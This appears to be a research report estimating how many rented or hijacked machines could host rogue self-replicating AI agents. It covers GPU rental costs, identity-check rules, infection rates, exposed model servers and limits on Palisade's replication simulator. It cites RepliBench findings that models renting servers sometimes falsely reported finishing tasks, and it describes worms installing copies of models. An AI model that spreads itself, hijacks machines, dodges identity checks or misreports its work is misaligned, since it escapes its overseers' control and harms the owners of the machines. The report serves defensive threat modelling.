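The number of agents a card can run depends mainly on how much memory the weights leave free for key-value caches. A 24 GB card running the 27B model has about 7 GB left, enough for one agent with a long text or three with texts of 32,768 tokens. For the 80 GB model, Guan and colleagues planned for three requests at once on an A100 and six on a 96 GB Blackwell card, which corresponds to the RTX PRO 6000.

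Kimi needs 24 cards with 80 GB each, or 1,920 GB in total. Weights and working space take up about 1,584 GB of that. Kimi's cache is compact enough that the other 336 GB has room for about 90 texts of 131,072 tokens each.

| Reference model | Rented hardware | Price per hour | Price per month | Agents at once | Monthly cost per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B model | One RTX 3090 | $0.20 | $143 | 1 to 3 | $48 to $143 |
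| 80 GB model | One A100 with 80 GB | $1.39 | $1,015 | 3 | $338 |
| 80 GB model | One RTX PRO 6000 | $1.46 | $1,063 | 6 | $177 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 H100s in three servers | $65.76 | $48,000 | About 90 | About $530 |

The A100 price is RunPod's, and the H100 price is the $2.74 neocloud customers paid. At AWS's price, the three servers for Kimi would cost about $105,000 a month. A single server with eight B300s could also hold Kimi, for about $62,000 at the typical marketplace price, but there was only one offer for that chip.

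If 90 agents share the servers, each Kimi agent costs only three or four times as much as an agent running alone on an RTX 3090. A single agent would cost the full $48,000. Sharing also slows each agent, because servers generating text for so many agents at once have to read most of the model's weights at every step. This limits each agent to about 14 tokens a second, and perhaps 7 in practice, which is still fast enough for work that can take days.

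An operator could halve these costs by having agents take turns, each using the model half the time. For a single agent with the 80 GB model, the GB10 is by far the cheapest option at $273 a month, but it generates text much more slowly than a data-centre card.

### When money is the limit

How much an agent could earn is far less certain than its rent, but it would have to earn at least enough to cover that rent. The 27B model's card costs $4.70 a day, which 39 minutes of work at the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour would cover. The servers for Kimi cost about $1,580 a day, or 218 hours of work at that wage. That is about 2.4 hours a day for each of the 90 agents.

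A person with a job could easily earn these amounts, but an agent has to find someone who will pay it and then do the work well enough. The model with the lowest rent is also the weakest, so it isn't necessarily the most likely to support itself. The best test here is an old one from 2025, in which the UK AI Security Institute found that models had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. That is little evidence of whether they could earn a steady income from real people.

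The number of machines that an operator can keep depends on outside money and on what the agents bring in. If *B* is the outside budget per month, *r* the monthly rent of a machine and *i* the monthly income of the agent on it, then the number of machines *N* satisfies *N* × *r* = *B* + *N* × *i*, which gives:

*N* = *B* ÷ (*r* − *i*)

With a budget of $10,000, an operator can rent 70 machines to run the 27B model at $143 a month each if the agents earn nothing. If each agent earns $100 a month, the operator can rent about 230. The number grows very quickly as income approaches the rent, and once income exceeds the rent, the budget no longer limits it. Growth then depends on how many machines are for rent and how long the agents can keep their accounts.

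A group of agents that cannot cover its rent therefore stays about as large as its sponsor can afford. The world's stock of GPUs hardly affects its size, because renting even 1 percent of that stock, 160,000 GPUs, at $2.74 an hour each would cost about $320 million a month. A budget of $1 million a month, which is large for a criminal group, would pay for about 7,000 RTX 3090s, 985 A100s or 20 copies of Kimi.

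Hardware can still run short locally. The example needs 70 RTX 3090s, more than twice the number of offers on 14 November, although some offers were for several cards. Kimi is harder to host on a marketplace because its servers should be in the same place. During a shortage like that of early 2026, even a customer who could pay for three servers might not find them available at the same time.

### Identity checks and customer-identification rules

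Cloud providers typically ask a new customer for an email address, a phone number and a way to pay. Banks go further with "know your customer" (KYC) checks, which establish who the customer is, often by comparing a photograph of the person with an identity document. Some cloud providers also ask for identity documents, but practice varies widely.

The US government has been trying to make such checks compulsory for foreign customers since January 2021. The *Executive Order on Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency* told the Secretary of Commerce to set minimum standards for companies that rent out computing infrastructure. Providers would have to keep records of each foreign customer's name, address and national identification number, as well as the means and source of payment, including card numbers or cryptocurrency wallets.

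Three years later the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed regulations to carry out the order. Each provider would need a customer identification programme covering new and existing accounts. The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* would extend this duty to foreign companies that resell American cloud services, and would require providers to report the training of large AI models. That reporting duty would not by itself reveal an agent running on rented machines, because it covers training a model rather than running a finished one.

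The consultation closed on 29 April 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, an undated entry in a database of digital regulation, lists the proposal as "processing consultation" from that date and shows no later step. If that is still true, the general identification rule is not in force, and providers decide for themselves how much identification to ask for.

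A different US rule on renting GPUs, which is easy to mistake for a customer-identification rule, took effect on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued the rule, which the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote to stop companies from getting around chip export controls by using data centres in third countries. Export controls had not previously prevented this. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export.

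The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips when the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of arithmetic speed. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 eight-GPU servers. The 24 H100s for Kimi are about 3 percent of that.

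The rule therefore targets companies that train and run models at scale, and a renter with a handful of servers is far below that scale. The rule may have an indirect effect, because data centres now have more reason to find out who their larger customers are and who owns those customers. Morrison Foerster advises operators to review their customer checks for this reason.

### Whether agents can obtain machines by themselves

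*RepliBench*, a 2025 paper by Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested whether AI agents could do the separate jobs needed to spread without human help. These jobs were obtaining money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping it running there. The team built 20 groups of tasks and simulated outside services, such as cloud providers and payment companies, where it could.

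Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed best. It had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task groups, and in 9 of the 20 when given the hardest versions of the tasks. One success in ten attempts is a generous standard for an agent that has to complete many steps in a row. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

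Obtaining machines was one of the models' strengths. AISI's *RepliBench* summary reports that the models could navigate providers' websites, rent suitably sized servers and handle cryptocurrency transactions. They failed completely at a simulated identity check that required a photograph and a matching identity document. AISI inferred that agents would face significant barriers in the ordinary financial system without human help. It expected the result to change soon because image generation had improved since the tests.

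Some of the failures may have had little to do with ability. Models sometimes reported finishing a task when they had done nothing, left out steps that seemed ethically dubious, or refused after noticing that the environment was simulated. A model trained to ignore such concerns could have scored higher.

In 2025 the models struggled to install copies of themselves that could then do the same on another machine, but by 2026 Qwen3.6-27B had done so in Palisade's demonstration. But Palisade's researchers rented the servers themselves, and Guan and colleagues' worm ran on an isolated network, so neither experiment tested whether a model could rent a server or pass an identity check.

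The failed identity check is the weakest basis for an estimate because it comes from a simple simulation with models that are now several generations old, and AISI predicted that the result would not last. An analyst should not assume that such checks keep current agents out. It is safer to assume that an agent with a willing human partner can obtain an account, and to treat the number of agents that could do so alone as unknown.

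### Whether providers and governments could cut off the supply

AI safety researchers disagree about how much stricter rules could achieve. Some think an agent's crimes would be hard to prevent but its purchases would be fairly easy to stop. To turn money into computing power, an agent needs a company to sell it some, and that company can ask questions, watch how customers use its machines and close accounts. A large group of agents would also be easier to detect than a small one. On this view, any government coalition able to slow AI development in general could also keep rogue agents short of computing power.

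Others reply that these rentals are too small and too common to block. A frontier-sized model may need only a few servers with eight GPUs each, and ordinary businesses rent such servers every day. To cut agents off entirely, every seller in every country would have to recognise which customers to refuse, and some governments might keep their rules loose to attract AI companies. In a single anecdote, one participant in the debate described renting three servers with eight H100s each, exactly what Kimi needs, without any identity check.

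The two sides are partly arguing about different goals. Those who think the supply is hard to cut off still expect the authorities to keep rogue agents away from most of the world's GPUs, and they doubt that agents could compete with well-funded companies. They claim only that a few dozen or a few hundred small groups could survive. The prices and offers above fit that view. Three servers are a tiny order in a market with dozens of sellers, while 10,000 GPUs would cost $20 million a month and require a contract with a company that knows who its customer is. Identity rules would therefore do more to limit how many machines agents can rent than to keep them from renting any. Rules that cover only American providers and their resellers would do even less, since they leave out foreign companies that own their hardware.

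### How a rented host differs from a hijacked one

A renter can pick a machine with a suitable GPU and enough memory from a list, whereas a hijacker has to find a vulnerable one. The renter also gets full control of the machine without an attack and can install the inference program openly. The 27B model's weights download in seconds over a fast data-centre connection.

Rented servers in data centres also stay on day and night, and providers expect heavy GPU use, whereas the owner of a hijacked gaming PC might notice that games had become slow. Marketplace machines are less dependable because their owners may want them back, and some sellers charge less if they can interrupt the rental at any time.

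The disadvantages of renting come from depending on a provider. The provider knows which account rented each machine, when and from where, and how the customer paid, and investigators can ask for those records. It can also switch a machine off at once, without first finding malware on it. Closing an account that rents 70 machines stops all of them, whereas the owners of 70 hijacked computers would each have to notice a problem. Rented machines also require continuing payment, and the customer loses them when the account runs out of money, while a hijacked computer costs its hijacker nothing as long as it goes unnoticed.

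A hijacked cloud account gives the intruder data-centre hardware that somebody else pays for, but the bill makes this hard to hide for long. At AWS's price, one server with eight H100s adds $1,146 a day. A large company might overlook that for a few weeks, but a small one would probably notice it on its next statement.

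## From capable machines to an estimate of the host pool

About 34,000 machines worldwide could plausibly host an agent with the 27B model at any one time, out of roughly 71 million with enough memory and speed. The central estimate is about 7,500 for the 80 GB model and about 70 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Each host estimate could easily be ten times too high or too low, mainly because nobody knows what share of capable machines an agent could take over and keep.

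### The factors and where they come from

The estimate multiplies five factors for each class of machine:

host pool = installed base × share capable × share an agent could take over × share online with memory free × share where setup works

For Windows PCs with graphics cards and the 27B model, the central calculation starts with 1.4 billion PCs, of which about 2.6 percent, or 37 million, are capable. If an agent could take over 0.3 percent of those, it would have 111,000 machines. If a quarter of these are online with enough free memory at a given moment, about 28,000 remain. If setup works on 70 percent of them, the result is about 19,000 hosts.

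The counts of capable machines come from surveys and sales figures, but the evidence for the other factors is much thinner.

The low value for the share of PCs that an agent could take over is 0.03 percent, based on StealC, malware that steals passwords from Windows computers. Shadowserver's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* (2026) lists infections on 384,781 different hardware IDs between July 2025 and June 2026, or about 0.03 percent of Windows PCs. WannaCry also infected hundreds of thousands of systems. The low value therefore describes an agent that controls about as many machines as one successful piece of malware infects.

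The high value of 3 percent is based on infections by password-stealing malware (infostealers) of all kinds. *Infostealers Doesn't Discriminate* (Bilodeau and Bergeron, 2026) reports that Flare, a company that monitors criminal markets, has collected more than 175 million infostealer logs, each holding the data stolen in one infection. If Flare collected them over five years, which is a guess, that is 35 million a year, or 2.5 percent of Windows PCs before removing repeat infections. The central value of 0.3 percent is the geometric mean of the low and high values.

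The assumed shares for Macs and servers are a third of these, because StealC runs only on Windows and large servers usually have professional administrators. Shadowserver also reports about 1.4 million WordPress websites hijacked in another campaign. If each site had its own server, that would be 2 percent of the world's 70 million servers. But many sites share a server, and an intruder who controls a website does not necessarily control the server it runs on, so 1 percent is a reasonable high value.

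If a home PC is on for eight hours a day and free of games and other heavy work for three-quarters of that time, it is available 25 percent of the time. These figures are also assumptions.

The evidence on setup is better. Guan and colleagues' worm got a local model and a working copy running in 68.8 percent of attempts. In Palisade's tests, reported by Air and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy in 16 of the 28 attempts (57 percent) in which it had gained full control. The rate was 30 percent for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and 83 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The high value of 90 percent allows for repeated attempts.

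| Factor | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could be taken over, Windows PCs | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% | Assumption, using StealC and Flare's logs |
| Could be taken over, Macs and servers | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | Assumption |
| Online with memory free, PCs and Macs | 10% | 25% | 50% | Assumption |
| Online with memory free, GPU servers | 5% | 20% | 50% | Assumption |
| Online, servers without GPUs | 80% | 90% | 100% | Assumption; the count of capable servers already leaves out those without free memory |
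| Setup works | 30% | 70% | 90% | Guan and colleagues, Air and colleagues |

The estimate uses different values for Kimi on GPU hardware because an agent would have to find about 1.6 TB of free GPU memory and set up many GPUs to work together. It assumes that 1, 5 or 20 percent of suitable racks and server groups have that much free memory, and that setup works in 10, 35 or 70 percent of cases. No experiment has tested either assumption. The count of suitable racks, servers and groups is 540,000, with an assumed range of 300,000 to 800,000.

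### Results for the three reference models

Each cell gives the low, central and high result.

| Class of machine | 27B model | 80 GB model | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows PCs | 150 / 19,000 / 1.1 million | 6 / 800 / 54,000 | 0 |
| Macs | 14 / 2,100 / 100,000 | 1 / 180 / 14,000 | 0 |
| GPU servers and racks | 1 / 250 / 16,000 | 1 / 200 / 12,000 | 0 / 9 / 1,100 |
| Servers without GPUs | 120 / 13,000 / 410,000 | 50 / 6,300 / 270,000 | 0 / 60 / 4,500 |
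| Phones, routers and other small devices | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 280 / 34,000 / 1.6 million | 60 / 7,500 / 350,000 | 0 / 70 / 5,600 |
| Likely range | 2,000 to 400,000 | 400 to 100,000 | 0 to 1,000 |

The low and high totals are extremes, because every factor would have to err in the same direction. If the errors are independent, an analyst can get a more realistic range by combining them on a logarithmic scale:

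combined ratio = 10^√(*a*² + *b*² + *c*² + *d*²)

Here *a* to *d* are the base-10 logarithms of the ratio between the central and low values of each factor. For Windows PCs and the 27B model, those ratios are 2.3 for the number of capable machines, 10 for the share an agent could take over, 2.5 for the share online and 2.3 for setup. Their product is about 130, but the formula gives about 16. Dividing 34,000 by 16 gives roughly 2,000, the bottom of the likely range. The same method with the high values gives the top.

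The share that an agent could take over accounts for most of this range. Better hardware surveys would therefore narrow it only slightly.

For the 80 GB model, most of the hosts in the central estimate are servers without GPUs, whose free memory is a guess. Excluding these servers lowers the estimate from 7,500 to about 1,200. Kimi's hosts are also mostly servers without GPUs, where the model runs slowly.

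### Adding rented machines

Rented machines need a separate estimate because money limits their number. At late-2026 prices, and assuming the agents earn no income, a budget pays for the following:

| Monthly budget | 27B model | 80 GB model | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 70 machines | 9 machines | None |
| $100,000 | 700 machines | 98 machines | 2 copies |
| $1 million | 7,000 machines | 985 machines | 20 copies |

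These numbers are for one operator, whereas the host pool is a worldwide total that all competing agents would have to share. For the 27B model, hijacking offers more machines than most operators could afford to rent. For Kimi, $1 million a month pays for 20 copies on fast GPUs, more than twice the nine GPU hosts in the central estimate. An operator who wants to run the largest models would therefore probably do better to rent.

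### A botnet of one million devices

A botnet's operator has already taken over its machines, so only the share of capable machines and the last two factors matter. The table compares three hypothetical botnets of a million devices each, using the central values.

| Type of device | Capable of running the 27B model | 27B hosts at any moment | Capable of running the 80 GB model | 80 GB hosts at any moment |
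|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras, routers and TV boxes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General PCs | 26,000 | 4,600 | 1,100 | 190 |
| Gaming PCs | 227,000 | 40,000 | 5,300 | 930 |

None of the three could run Kimi. The row for general PCs uses the average for all Windows machines, including office computers, so a botnet of home PCs would probably have a somewhat higher share of capable machines. The row for gaming PCs uses the corrected Steam shares: 2.7 percent with 24 GB or more of graphics memory, 12 percent with 16 GB, and 8 percent with a 12 GB card and fast enough RAM. If the agent needs the whole model in fast memory, only machines with 24 GB or more of graphics memory count, and the number of capable machines falls to 27,000 for gaming PCs and 3,600 for general PCs.

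Real botnets of home PCs may fall between the two rows, because criminals often disguise malware as game cheats and add-ons. *One Out of Four Infostealer Victims Have Corporate Infrastructure Access* (Bergeron, 2026) reports that gaming downloads caused 43 percent of the infections with a known source in a 2025 sample of 10,198 infected computers. *How Gamers Became Cybercrime's Favorite Target* (Ruellan, 2025) found a similar share, 41.47 percent, among 50,000 infected devices.

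If 43 percent of a million infected machines were gaming PCs and the rest were average PCs, about 113,000 could run the 27B model. That is more than four times as many as in a botnet of only average PCs. This estimate is probably too high because many victims wanted cheats for games such as Roblox and Minecraft, which run on cheap laptops.

### Common errors in such estimates

Multiplying average shares can go wrong, as the gaming figures show, because the formula treats the chance of infection as unrelated to hardware when the same habits can influence both. Bilodeau and Bergeron judged that 82 percent of the victims in the same sample had technical skills, and such people may well own better computers than average. But 54 percent of victims infected through PC repair tools had low-value computers. These effects partly offset each other, though an analyst can't assume they cancel exactly.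 Using separate shares for each class of machine reduces the problem, and data on the hardware of infected machines would solve it.

Assuming that all Windows PCs are as capable as gamers' PCs is a larger error. On Steam, 22.7 percent of PCs could run the 27B model. Applying that share to all 1.4 billion Windows PCs would give about 318 million capable PCs with graphics cards instead of 37 million, and the later factors would then multiply a number almost nine times too high.

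An estimate of data-centre hosts comes out about ten times too high if it starts from Nvidia's 16 million GPUs instead of the 1.5 million servers and racks that hold them.

Totals for a whole year cause a similar problem. The number of infected machines at any moment is roughly:

machines at once = new machines per day × average number of days each one stays infected

StealC's 384,781 devices over 348 days average about 1,100 a day. If an attacker kept control of each one for 30 days, there would be about 33,000 at once, less than a tenth of the total. Infostealers often don't stay on the computer at all, because they can copy the data they target in a single run. By this measure, even the low value of 0.03 percent is high for an agent that loses its machines quickly.

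An estimate should also give hosts and agents separately, because the number of agents per host varies widely. With the 27B model, a gaming PC can run one to three agents, while an 80 GB GPU has room for about 30, so a server with eight such GPUs could support 240. The central estimate for the 27B model includes about 140 eight-GPU servers. If all their GPUs were free, these servers could support about 34,000 agents, perhaps as many as the 19,000 PCs could. Kimi, by contrast, needs three servers to hold one copy of the model on older hardware.

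### What scans of exposed model servers show

Nobody has observed an AI agent spreading across the internet in this way, but researchers have counted computers that already run open-weight models and accept requests from strangers. Most of these counts cover Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own machine. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but users can open it to the internet, deliberately or by accident, and it does not require a password.

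SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, which scans the internet, looked for such machines over 293 days. *Silent Brothers*, the SentinelLABS report, counts 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries. Only about 23,000 kept reappearing, and 36 percent of all hosts appeared just once. About 5,000 had both capable setups and high availability, and were online 87 percent of the time on average.

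*Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger difference between the total and the number present at once. Almost daily scans for Ollama found 152,137 addresses over a year but only 16,059 on the last day, a ratio of 9.5 to 1. Half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer. With about 417 new addresses a day, each seen on 32 days on average, the formula for machines at once gives about 13,000, close to the actual daily average of 13,254.

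The two groups differ on where the machines are. SentinelLABS classified 56 percent of hosts as belonging to telecom networks, which include home internet providers. When it grouped the same hosts by type of infrastructure, large cloud companies and telecom or residential networks each had 32 percent. Xu and colleagues classified addresses by the names that network operators give them. Among named addresses, 57 percent belonged to cloud and hosting companies and 22 percent to home or telecom connections, but more than half of all addresses had no name. Weighted by the number of days each address was online, China had 29 percent of observations and the United States had 22 percent.

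Neither group measured memory or graphics cards directly, so the models on the machines are the best clue to their hardware. In SentinelLABS's data, the most common model size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26 percent of hosts, and 72 percent of all model versions, quantized or not, were in 4-bit formats. A 14-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up about 8 GB, so a machine that runs one may or may not have the 19 GB that the 27B model needs. The most common model in Xu and colleagues' data had only 135 million parameters and a 271 MB file, but the machines that run it are not necessarily small, because people can also run a small model on a large computer.

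Qwen3's mixture-of-experts models, the smallest of which has 30 billion parameters, give a better indication. Xu and colleagues recorded 206,117 daily sightings of them, or about 700 a day since Qwen released the first in late April 2025. That is roughly 5 percent of the exposed machines. Some of these machines may have had the file on disk without enough memory to run it well, and other exposed machines could have run such a model but did not have one. Still, the number of exposed Ollama machines that can run a model of the 27B class is probably in the hundreds or low thousands, far below the headline figure of 175,000.

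Ollama scans miss other programs that run models. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) lists 6,077 exposed servers with vLLM and 4,234 with llama.cpp in April 2025. The vLLM servers are especially relevant because people mostly use that program on GPUs. Counts of Ollama servers also vary widely. According to NewMaxx (2026), the security company Cyera estimated in May 2026 that roughly 300,000 were exposed. That is nearly 19 times the number Xu and colleagues saw three months earlier, on the last day of their count. Growth is unlikely to explain the difference, since their daily count had risen by only 53 percent in a year.

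Anyone who finds an exposed server can send requests to its model, which could help a remote-inference agent, but hosting an agent there requires enough control of the machine to install and run the agent's own software. SentinelLABS found that 48 percent of hosts offered models that can use tools, which does not mean that those models had any tools connected.

### Hardware of machines that attackers took over

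Published hardware data on compromised machines is scarce. The clearest example is in Darktrace's *How attackers abuse the Chinese Nezha monitoring tool*, which describes 141 servers listed on a control panel that an attacker left open to the internet. Most had one or two processor cores and less than 4 GB of RAM. Only 45 were still online, and many had their processors fully in use, possibly because other intruders were mining cryptocurrency on them. Few if any of these servers could have run the 27B model.

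Other attackers have reached much better hardware. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a campaign against Ray, a program that spreads AI work across many computers. The attackers mined cryptocurrency on the machines and looked for larger ones in particular. The compromised systems included a cluster with A100 GPUs and another with 1 TB of memory. Criminals can therefore sometimes get onto machines suitable for the 80 GB model, but this campaign doesn't show how often.

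Lumelsky and Elbaz also report more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet. If all of them were GPU machines, they would make up about 15 percent of the world's total, but Ray also runs on ordinary servers, and some of those counted are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* reports just over 1,000 exposed servers running ComfyUI, a program for generating images. People usually run ComfyUI on a graphics card, so this group may contain a higher share of capable machines than the Ray servers do.

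| Source | What it counted | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS | 175,108 Ollama hosts over 293 days, about 23,000 of them persistent | Hardware, and machines that don't accept outside requests |
| Xu and colleagues | 152,137 Ollama addresses in a year, 16,059 on the last day | The same, and machines that change address count more than once |
| Lumelsky and Elbaz | More than 230,000 exposed Ray servers | How many are decoys and how many have GPUs |
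| Darktrace | 141 compromised servers, mostly with under 4 GB of RAM | Other attackers, who may choose larger machines |
| Shadowserver | 384,781 PCs infected with StealC in a year | Hardware, and how long each infection lasted |

These observations fit the central estimate for GPU servers, about 250 hosts for the 27B model. They give less support to the estimate of 13,000 servers without GPUs. Most large servers run databases or business software and no AI model, so the Ollama scans would not find them. But if compromised servers usually resemble those in Darktrace's sample, 13,000 is too high.

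Privately held infostealer logs could provide better evidence about infected PCs than the assumption that these machines have average hardware. Infostealers commonly record details of the computer they infect, and *Tracking What Works* (2026) used 53,896 logs with such details from the summer of 2025 to study how victims were tricked into installing the malware. Someone with access to the same logs could count the graphics cards and memory sizes in them, if those fields are complete enough.

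### What a finite host pool does to Palisade's simulator

Palisade's public simulator uses success rates and copying times from its experiments and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. The Decoder reports that a simulation with Claude Opus reached 13,000 copies in twelve hours. Palisade calls this an upper limit.

Growing from one copy to 13,000 in twelve hours means doubling about every 53 minutes. At that rate there would be 169 million copies after 24 hours, more than twice the number of machines that can run even the 27B model.

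With a limited number of hosts, growth slows as agents use them up. A standard way to model this is logistic growth:

copies = *K* ÷ (1 + (*K* − 1) ÷ *U*)

*K* is the size of the host pool, and *U* is the number of copies there would be with unlimited targets.

| Host pool | Copies after 12 hours | Copies after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 13,000 | 169 million |
| 400,000 (27B model, top of likely range) | 12,600 | 399,000 |
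| 34,000 (27B model, central) | 9,400 | 34,000 |
| 7,500 (80 GB model, central) | 4,800 | 7,500 |
| 2,000 (27B model, bottom of likely range) | 1,700 | 2,000 |
| 70 (Kimi, central) | 70 | 70 |

The limit changes the central 27B case only modestly after twelve hours but greatly after a day. Guan and colleagues saw this slowdown in practice. Their worm spread roughly linearly at first, then slowed as it approached the limit of 33 hosts and those left were mostly difficult ones.

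The table is still far too favourable to the agent, because it assumes that every copy knows where the remaining hosts are. The central pool of 34,000 is spread among about 1.6 billion PCs, Macs and servers, or one machine in every 47,000. If each copy could check 1,000 machines an hour, it would need about 47 hours to find a host, and after twelve hours there would be an average of 1.3 copies instead of 9,400. At 100,000 machines an hour, there would be about 1,000 copies. These search speeds are illustrative, since Palisade did not test large-scale searching. Air and colleagues note that only a small fraction of servers reachable from the internet have suitable GPUs.

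The growth rate is also too high, because Opus installed copies of a Qwen model, which would have succeeded much less often at spreading further.

### How model size and memory prices change the estimate

If a future model matched the 27B model's ability in half the memory, it would need about 10 GB instead of 19. A 12 GB graphics card could hold the whole model, and PCs with 8 GB cards could keep part of it in RAM and still run it fast enough. The number of capable PCs would rise from 37 million to about 101 million. Macs with 16 GB of memory would also qualify, raising the number of capable Macs from 12 million to about 72 million.

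If 30 million ordinary servers have 10 GB free and the other factors stay the same, the host pool would grow from 34,000 to about 85,000. Office PCs with 32 GB of fast RAM and no graphics card could add about 20,000 more.

Halving the memory requirement would matter less for the larger models. The 80 GB model would need about 40 GB, so Macs with 64 GB could run it and the number of capable Macs would triple to 3 million. But almost all data-centre GPUs can already hold that model. Kimi would fit on a single server with eight H200s, which would at most double the number of suitable racks, servers and groups. It would still be too large for nearly all personal computers.

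A memory shortage would have a smaller and slower effect, because it makes new computers more expensive but does not remove old ones. Suppose the number of capable PCs and Macs would normally grow by 20 percent a year, and a shortage cuts that growth to 5 percent. After two years there would be 54 million capable machines instead of 71 million. The host pool would be about 37,000 instead of 44,000, a reduction of one-sixth.

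| Change to the central estimate for the 27B model | Host pool |
|---|---|
| No change | 34,000 |
| An agent can take over ten times as many machines | 340,000 |
| An agent can take over a tenth as many machines | 3,400 |
| Only GPU servers, Macs and PCs with 24 GB cards count | 5,000 |
| No servers without GPUs count | 22,000 |
| Setup always works | 49,000 |
| The same ability fits in half the memory | 85,000 |
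| Two years of normal upgrades | 44,000 |
| Two years of upgrades during a memory shortage | 37,000 |

A shortage would affect rented machines sooner. Between October 2025 and March 2026, H100 contract prices rose enough that a fixed budget could rent 28 percent fewer GPUs.
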